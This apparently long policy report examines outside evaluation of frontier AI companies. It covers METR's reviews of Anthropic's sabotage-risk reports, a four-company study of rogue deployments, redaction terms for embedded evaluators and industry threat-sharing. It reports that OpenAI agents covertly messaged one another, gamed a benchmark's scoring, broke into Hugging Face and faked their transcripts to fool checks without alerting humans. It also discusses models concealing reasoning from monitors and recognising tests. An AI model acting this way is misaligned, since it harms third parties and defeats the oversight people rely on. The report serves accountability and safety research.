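METR received a draft on 20 August 2025, along with a critique by one of Anthropic's teams. It sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each. To catch misstatements, METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. It had done only one such interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

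The checklist probably produced the review's most useful result. A model's written reasoning is good evidence of its aims only if training hasn't taught it to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outside readers could not have caught the mistake, because the checklist answers are confidential.

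METR's main remaining disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with secret aims would have to work out how to conceal them, and that Opus 4 couldn't do this without writing its plans down. METR thought concealment might not require a plan, because training could make the model habitually leave such thoughts unwritten. The model might also recognise tests without writing that down, which would also weaken Anthropic's alignment tests. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

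That reason gets weaker as models improve. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR thought it might have missed more. METR was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

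The May review was the harshest. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic's argument also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR took up that question in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

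METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

The conclusion of a bad argument can still be true, and a reviewer may have other reasons to believe it. METR had its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated research in a key field.

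A calculation with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a reviewer starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the model can automate research in some important field, which is odds of 1 to 9. A small staff survey then finds no sign of it. Suppose the survey would come out this way 90% of the time if the model lacked the ability, and 60% of the time if it had it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two chances:

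1/9 × 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.074, or a probability of about 7%

The survey has barely changed the reviewer's mind. Now suppose that outside tests and months of public use also turn up nothing, and that this would happen 95% of the time if the model lacked the ability but only 5% of the time if it had it:

0.074 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.004, or about 0.4%

A reviewer who rejects the survey, and with it all of the company's evidence, gets an answer of about 0.6%, which leads to nearly the same conclusion.

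However, much of METR's reassuring evidence arrived after Anthropic had released the model, so it can't have justified the release. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but this doesn't mean it agreed that Anthropic had shown this before the release. A company that relied on a lack of incidents after release would have to release each model to find out whether doing so was safe.

An uneventful record is also weaker evidence about sabotage than about automated research. Someone who used a public model to automate a whole field would probably tell people, but a model that was good at sabotage would try to avoid visible incidents.

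METR agreed with Anthropic in three final verdicts, but its reviews also contain plenty of criticism. Readers who saw only the verdicts might suspect leniency, since METR depends on companies for access. A regulator could learn more from the list of weak claims than from the verdict.

### Four companies at once

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

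Like the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, this one covers the whole company, including models it hasn't released. METR intends to repeat it periodically.

The report is about "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents had the means to start one, whether they might have a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand strong countermeasures. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. It did not claim to have found a rogue deployment under way.

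At the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, no company removed information that was important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can't judge the importance of missing text themselves, but someone who has seen it can. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what is important. METR says the companies' redactions also removed some interesting supporting details that it did not consider important enough to note.

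The list of participants has a similar problem, because any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its confidential information. If a company with alarming results had left, the report would have been more reassuring and readers would not have known why. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The report is therefore more useful for judging the state of the industry than for judging which company is safest.

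### How the agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in began with a test called ExploitGym. An agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag in roughly 30–40% of cases. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 included 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

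The agents could all install software from the same internal store. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there that other agents could see, and it used a folder name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were leaving messages this way. METR found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would check their transcripts and disqualify cheats. Most of what the agents did over the next few days, including the break-in, was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

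On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and spreading through its systems. About 700 agents took part. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped running for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours quickly joined in. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and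 none that alerted one.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. They also developed ways to fake their transcripts, which would show one command while the agent ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked entries. The faked entries METR found were all small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones.

### What six days could establish

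Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation and add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting. OpenAI also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, but they were helping with its own inquiry.

METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but visited three times. At first they had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later about 285. To see how much was missing, they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three in their data. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and could trace roughly a quarter, so the investigators were missing most of the attack.

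OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. METR sampled 100 new messages and matched 99 to an agent in the data. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one miss in 100 means up to about 5% of the messages could have come from agents that METR never saw. Other auditors could use this method to test whether records are complete without relying on the company's word.

The extra data also changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked some of their records, so a report written after the planned two days would have left this out. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back.

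The investigators could not read everything, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large part of the data for one chart, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. They warned that this could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

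Some of the findings are firmer than others. The message count comes mainly from searching the text for simple patterns. The figure of 700 attackers and the breakdown of their motives come from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments, and METR had little time to check the model's classification of motives.

OpenAI had blocked access to the main model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so METR could not test the reasons the agents gave for joining the attack.

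The seven agreed questions also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were out of scope, as was the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. It also believes that the agents' unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which they were allowed to work together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also admitted missing several warnings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has outside confirmation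 of much of what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of why they did it and why nobody stopped them sooner.

METR's report includes evidence that OpenAI's own report lacks. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models. METR published raw excerpts, which OpenAI limited to 30, and paraphrased others.

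### Did any review change a company's decision?

The best-documented changes are to the companies' own reports. An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. In 2026 METR expected Anthropic to revise both of its reports on Opus 4.6. There is also slight evidence of a change in training. METR had advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' written reasoning, and later noted that the company had suggested steps in this direction for future models.

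The Hugging Face case is less clear. OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices on 18 August, eight days before METR published. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its main safety framework, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause and new security protocols. By then METR had finished its visits and sent OpenAI several private drafts, so it could have had some influence. But OpenAI attributes its new safeguards to the incident itself and to the abilities of its upcoming model, Astra, and METR had agreed not to assess the remedies. METR clearly changed only one decision, which concerned the investigation. OpenAI had at first decided not to assemble a fuller set of transcripts, to save time, but it supplied one after METR showed how much was missing.

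Reviews before release have had clearer effects on products and tests. OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations that outside reviewers made before it released gpt-oss, and said it had fixed the jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5. UK AISI also reported in December 2025 that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that such findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make deployment decisions, but it doesn't name a decision that changed.

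None of the seven reviews in the table is known to have made a company delay or cancel a release. Most came too late to do so. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports, for example, covered models that were already on sale. A company might also drop a model after a private warning without saying so, leaving no public evidence that the review had worked.

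## Who decides what an embedded evaluator may publish?

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside a company for months, using its tools and talking to its staff. An embedded evaluator learns far more than it can publish, so the company's power to remove material from the evaluator's report matters about as much as the access does.

### The bank-examiner comparison

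Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Under his plan, every frontier company would give a team such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

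Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. A supervisor who is there all year can see a risky decision as it develops, rather than mostly seeing what the bank has prepared for a visit. An embedded evaluator could likewise notice a training run going wrong before there is a finished model to test.

But bank supervisors work for a public authority, and the bank can't remove them. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that METR has close social ties to people at AI companies, ties that it discloses. The comparison is also weak on publication. American supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, which is tolerable because they can order a bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so most of its influence comes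 from what it tells the public.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Neither phrase settles whether evaluators may publish their evidence, because an evaluator can have full control over its conclusions and still be unable to publish the evidence for them.

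### What evaluators asked for

Within a week of Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several people who run evaluation groups. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. The company doesn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
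2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings, evidence, methods and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board directly.
4. The company can't retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering result, whether by suing or by cutting off its funding.
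5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior staff who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The third condition allows redaction only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The word "critical" matters because a company can call nearly everything it knows intellectual property. The condition also sets a time limit on redaction, so that a company can't hold up a report by reviewing it indefinitely.

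Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

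The fear is reasonable, but both remedies have drawbacks. Employees may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies would do little harm if it covered only individuals, but a ban covering whole organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose one of the few groups able to compare them.

Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial secrets can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge risk. For example, a rival would like to know how much computing power a company spends on each kind of training, but an evaluator needs those figures to tell whether a model improved because AI helped design it or because the company used more chips.

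### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The six members have company computers and desks, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see what Anthropic couldn't publish and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

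Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to remove sensitive findings that fall into predefined categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The outside assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal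 workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. The fourth organisation is Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it does less than the other assessments to help an outsider decide whether to believe OpenAI.

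The published terms are easiest to compare for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | The Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Several organisations at each company |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, data, records and staff | Equal to that of senior staff doing comparable work |
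| Subject | Models and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | Models, serious incidents and company practices |
| What the company can remove | Sensitive information in predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Only what would harm a critical interest on a short list |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Its methods, its access and the terms it works under |

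METR's entry in the last row comes from its own published approach to transparency. These rights to describe redactions are probably the most useful protection in either agreement, because a company that hides evidence can't also hide that something important is missing. The terms on what a company may remove are weaker. "Confidential" covers much more than the Forum's "critical interests", and a ban on redacting findings only because they are unfavourable won't help much when those findings are also confidential, as many will be.

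### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

As an invented example, suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model tried to switch off a monitor in May and that the team quietly fixed the problem. If Apollo found the attempt in the logs, it could report it as its own finding, subject to the usual redactions. If the logs no longer existed, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the account.

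This rule has some merit. Employees can misremember, and they may talk more freely if they know their remarks won't be published. The company would also find it harder to disown a formal attestation than an engineer's remark.

But employees' accounts are most valuable where records are sparse, and the rule lets OpenAI decide what the public hears in those cases. Apollo's right to report a refusal only partly makes up for this. Readers will reasonably suspect that a refusal matters if OpenAI attests to nearly everything else, but they'll learn very little from any single refusal if OpenAI refuses often and cites trade secrets each time. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it asked for and how many it got.

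### How METR measured Anthropic's acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how redaction works in practice. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because if a company's models help build better models, their capabilities could advance faster than its safety work.

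Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff into the work between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and Anthropic's use of AI. The company didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

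The main measurement uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, much as CAISI's method did for GLM-5.2. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed this index since October 2025 with how fast they had climbed it between March 2024 and then:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
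| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The overall judgment applies only to tasks with clear criteria for success, so it may not carry over to messier work.

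METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would have added about 0.8 times the old pace. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace.

These numbers are relevant to a commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the full version, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

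### What the redactions took out

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the press reported in October. It let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely, but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

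By contrast, no redaction in METR's four-company report from the spring affected the conclusions unless the text said so. The subject probably explains much of the difference. An evaluator can often describe how an agent might escape its monitors without telling rivals how to train a better agent, whereas evidence about what makes Anthropic's research faster is much closer to instructions they could follow.

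Cotra wants evaluators to be open, partly in the hope that rival companies will learn from what evaluators publish. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information in private. When the evidence is about the speed of research, that hope conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting it.

### What a reader can still infer

METR's overall judgment, about 2, is very close to the 1.9 from the benchmark analysis it could publish, so the redacted evidence didn't move METR far from the public number. That evidence may have confirmed the number, or some of it may have supported a higher number and some a lower one. It doesn't seem to have narrowed the uncertainty, since METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the interval from the benchmarks alone. That is consistent with METR's description of much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations.

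Readers can also consider METR's prior expectations. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Since the team started out sceptical and ended up at a factor of two, it had presumably seen persuasive evidence, though this could have been the published scores of Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the models on sale could still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump.

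Readers have to take other conclusions almost entirely on trust. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check whether METR overlooked, say, a shortage of chips.

In a letter of 4 December to a committee of the British parliament, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This adds a little support, but it's hard to say whether agreeing served Anthropic's interests. A doubling of its pace might worry regulators but please investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares.

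The assessment revealed that Anthropic was less certain about the speed-up from AI than its public statements had made clear. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up below a factor of two, though it called the effect significant. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

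A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No outsider could have caught the difference between the two versions, and Anthropic let METR publish it. This is decent evidence that Anthropic wasn't using redaction simply to avoid embarrassment.

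Keeping the full assessment from everyone else is harder to defend. When the parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full version. Anthropic's worry about helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, and perhaps not to send it to a committee that normally works in public. It is a weaker reason to withhold it from a second evaluator bound to secrecy. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the security of its models. If its staff read the full version and said whether they agreed with METR, the public would have a second opinion without Anthropic's rivals learning anything new.

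### Does OpenAI's programme keep its promise?

Altman pledged employee-level access, and OpenAI has given four organisations access to selected material for agreed purposes. Mowshowitz concludes that this doesn't meet the pledge, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord on AI and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to a fuller programme.

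He is right about the pledge, and the shortfall matters in practice because a company that sets the scope of an investigation can unintentionally leave out its worst problem. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, the agreed questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. An evaluator with an employee's access could have investigated both.

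Still, bounded work has advantages at this stage. Six people can't examine a whole company in four months, but they have a fair chance of finishing work on a narrow question. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR will also set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample versions of the model from different points in training, which should let it study the kind of question it couldn't pursue in the summer. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers will see at least some of the gaps.

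Mowshowitz also welcomes the programme, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Anthropic's wider access did not lead to a report that outsiders can fully check either. If OpenAI let Apollo publish most of its evidence on four narrow claims, the public could learn more than from a broad assessment with the most informative parts missing. Apollo's two reports will show how often OpenAI asked for redactions and refused attestations. After the four months, OpenAI will have to decide whether to widen access, and by then it will be much harder to say that the evaluators are untried.

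## Who shares threat information about AI, and why do they hold back?

Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because that evidence might help other AI developers, but it has also agreed to share warnings about certain dangers with five other companies. A company that finds a new jailbreak has some reason to tell its rivals, since the same jailbreak may work on their models. But most of this sharing is voluntary, and companies also have reasons to withhold what they know.

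### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

The best-known private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that dates from July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* revealed that all the members had signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

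- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt it, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a frontier model or tamper with it. Members can share who they think is responsible, how the attack works, and indicators, which are specific traces such as an account name or network address.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting on its own.

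Security companies have traded the first two kinds of information for years. Sharing the third is more unusual, because a company would be warning competitors that its own product may be dangerous. This information is also commercially sensitive, since learning that an unreleased model can do something gives competitors a strong hint that it's possible.

The agreement therefore limits what recipients can do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A member that learned of a new hacking ability in a rival's model could design a test for it, but couldn't use the information to plan a competing product. This restriction must be hard to enforce, because the staff who read the warning can't forget it.

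According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In June its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee about the channel, but he gave no example of a warning that a member had sent or acted on (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

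Outsiders can't see how many warnings members send, which companies send them, how quickly they arrive or how often they lead a recipient to fix something. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the channel was implemented and used, and the later updates clarify little. The Forum has a good reason to keep a collection of working jailbreaks secret, but it could publish the number of warnings in each category and the typical delay without helping an attacker.

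### Warnings about copied models

In April 2026 AI companies were also sharing information about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies normally use the technique on their own models, but the industry calls it adversarial when someone does it at scale in violation of the provider's terms of service.

Meserole told Congress that adversarial distillation is a security threat because the copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, which would help hackers linked to their governments. If they then released the copied model openly, criminals could use it too.

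Copying also threatens the original developer's profits, since the copy can compete without the same development costs. The warnings probably protect both the public and the companies' business, and it's hard to say in what proportion. If the companies would have shared a particular warning even if the copied model had good safeguards and stayed closed, their motive was mostly commercial. The Forum's rule that members may use shared information only for safety and security doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because it also gives members a reason to describe a commercial problem as a security problem.

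### How sharing centres work

Other industries share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes them as hubs for the owners and operators of important services such as water, finance and healthcare. If a hospital finds malicious software on its network, for example, it sends the centre the file's hash and the network address the software was contacting. The centre's analysts check the report, remove the hospital's name and send the rest to other hospitals, which can block the file and the address before the same attackers reach them.

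AI companies would be useful members of a network for sharing threat information because they can see attackers using their models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that Anthropic's monitoring detected an attack in which the human operators only supervised.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that a draft memo was still going through the government and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to design the centre well enough that the industry wouldn't later set up a parallel one. The government has not announced a launch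 since.

Some people doubt that the centre is needed. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, takes this view in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole likewise argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. This makes sense for ordinary attacks, since a break-in at an AI company looks much like one anywhere else, but less sense for jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities. A water company can't fix a jailbreak, although it may need to know that a new model is good at attacking water systems.

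The government has meanwhile set up a narrower scheme called Gold Eagle. In July 2026 it formed a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share the software flaws that AI finds, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CISA scaled the scheme back a month later. It now sorts reports and removes duplicates before passing them to an existing platform for handling software flaws, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Commentators have asked whether the platform's team can cope with the number of flaws AI will find, and whether attackers will target a platform that holds so many unfixed flaws.

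### Who is outside the Forum's channel

The Forum's agreement covers only its six members. It leaves out SpaceX's AI division, Nvidia, smaller American developers, academic researchers, and the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models. Meta and OpenAI, which are members, have also released open-weight models.

It makes sense to keep the group small because a collection of jailbreaks is useful to attackers, and each additional member is another place it could leak from. Members are also more likely to speak frankly in front of five companies than 100.

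But if the six members fix a jailbreak and a smaller company never hears about it, attackers may move to the smaller company's product. Academics often discover jailbreaks too, and those outside the channel may not know whether a jailbreak is new or how to reach every company it affects.

Open-weight developers need warnings before release, since they can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The most valuable warning might be that a certain kind of training unexpectedly made a rival's model much better at biology, but that is probably also the warning the rival is least willing to give.

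Excluding Chinese companies has a similar drawback. Moonshot AI's Kimi models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the world would be safer if Moonshot knew about some of the dangers that American companies have found. But American companies have to consider export controls, and they accuse some Chinese developers of copying their models. Meserole asked for guidance on what companies can share under export control law as well as antitrust law. A warning that describes a danger without explaining how to produce it would be easiest to send abroad.

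The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies first. In August, an alliance of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia proposed a broader scheme. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a confidential exchange for incidents and near misses that would treat open and proprietary systems alike and would not let any single vendor control its findings. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable part. An agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, and there is usually no software patch to announce. The proposal was still a draft, and a group this large will find it harder to keep secrets than the Forum does.

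### Why a company might keep quiet

Suppose companies A and B each discover a different jailbreak that works on both companies' models. In this example, which uses invented figures, a warning is worth 5 points to the company that receives it, because it can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. Sending a warning loses the sender 2 points, because it requires legal work, causes embarrassment and helps a competitor.

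| | B warns A | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A warns B** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| **A keeps quiet** | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

A is better off by 2 if it keeps quiet, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If each company considers only its own payoff, neither sends a warning and both get 0, although both could have gained 3 by sending warnings to each other. A company that takes warnings without giving any is free riding.

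Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to share. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, and that the group expels any company it catches withholding. A company that always shares can expect an average of ten rounds at 3 each, or 30 in total. If the others always notice when a company withholds, the free rider gains 5 once and then nothing. But if they notice only one time in 20, a company that always withholds can expect

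5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 34.5

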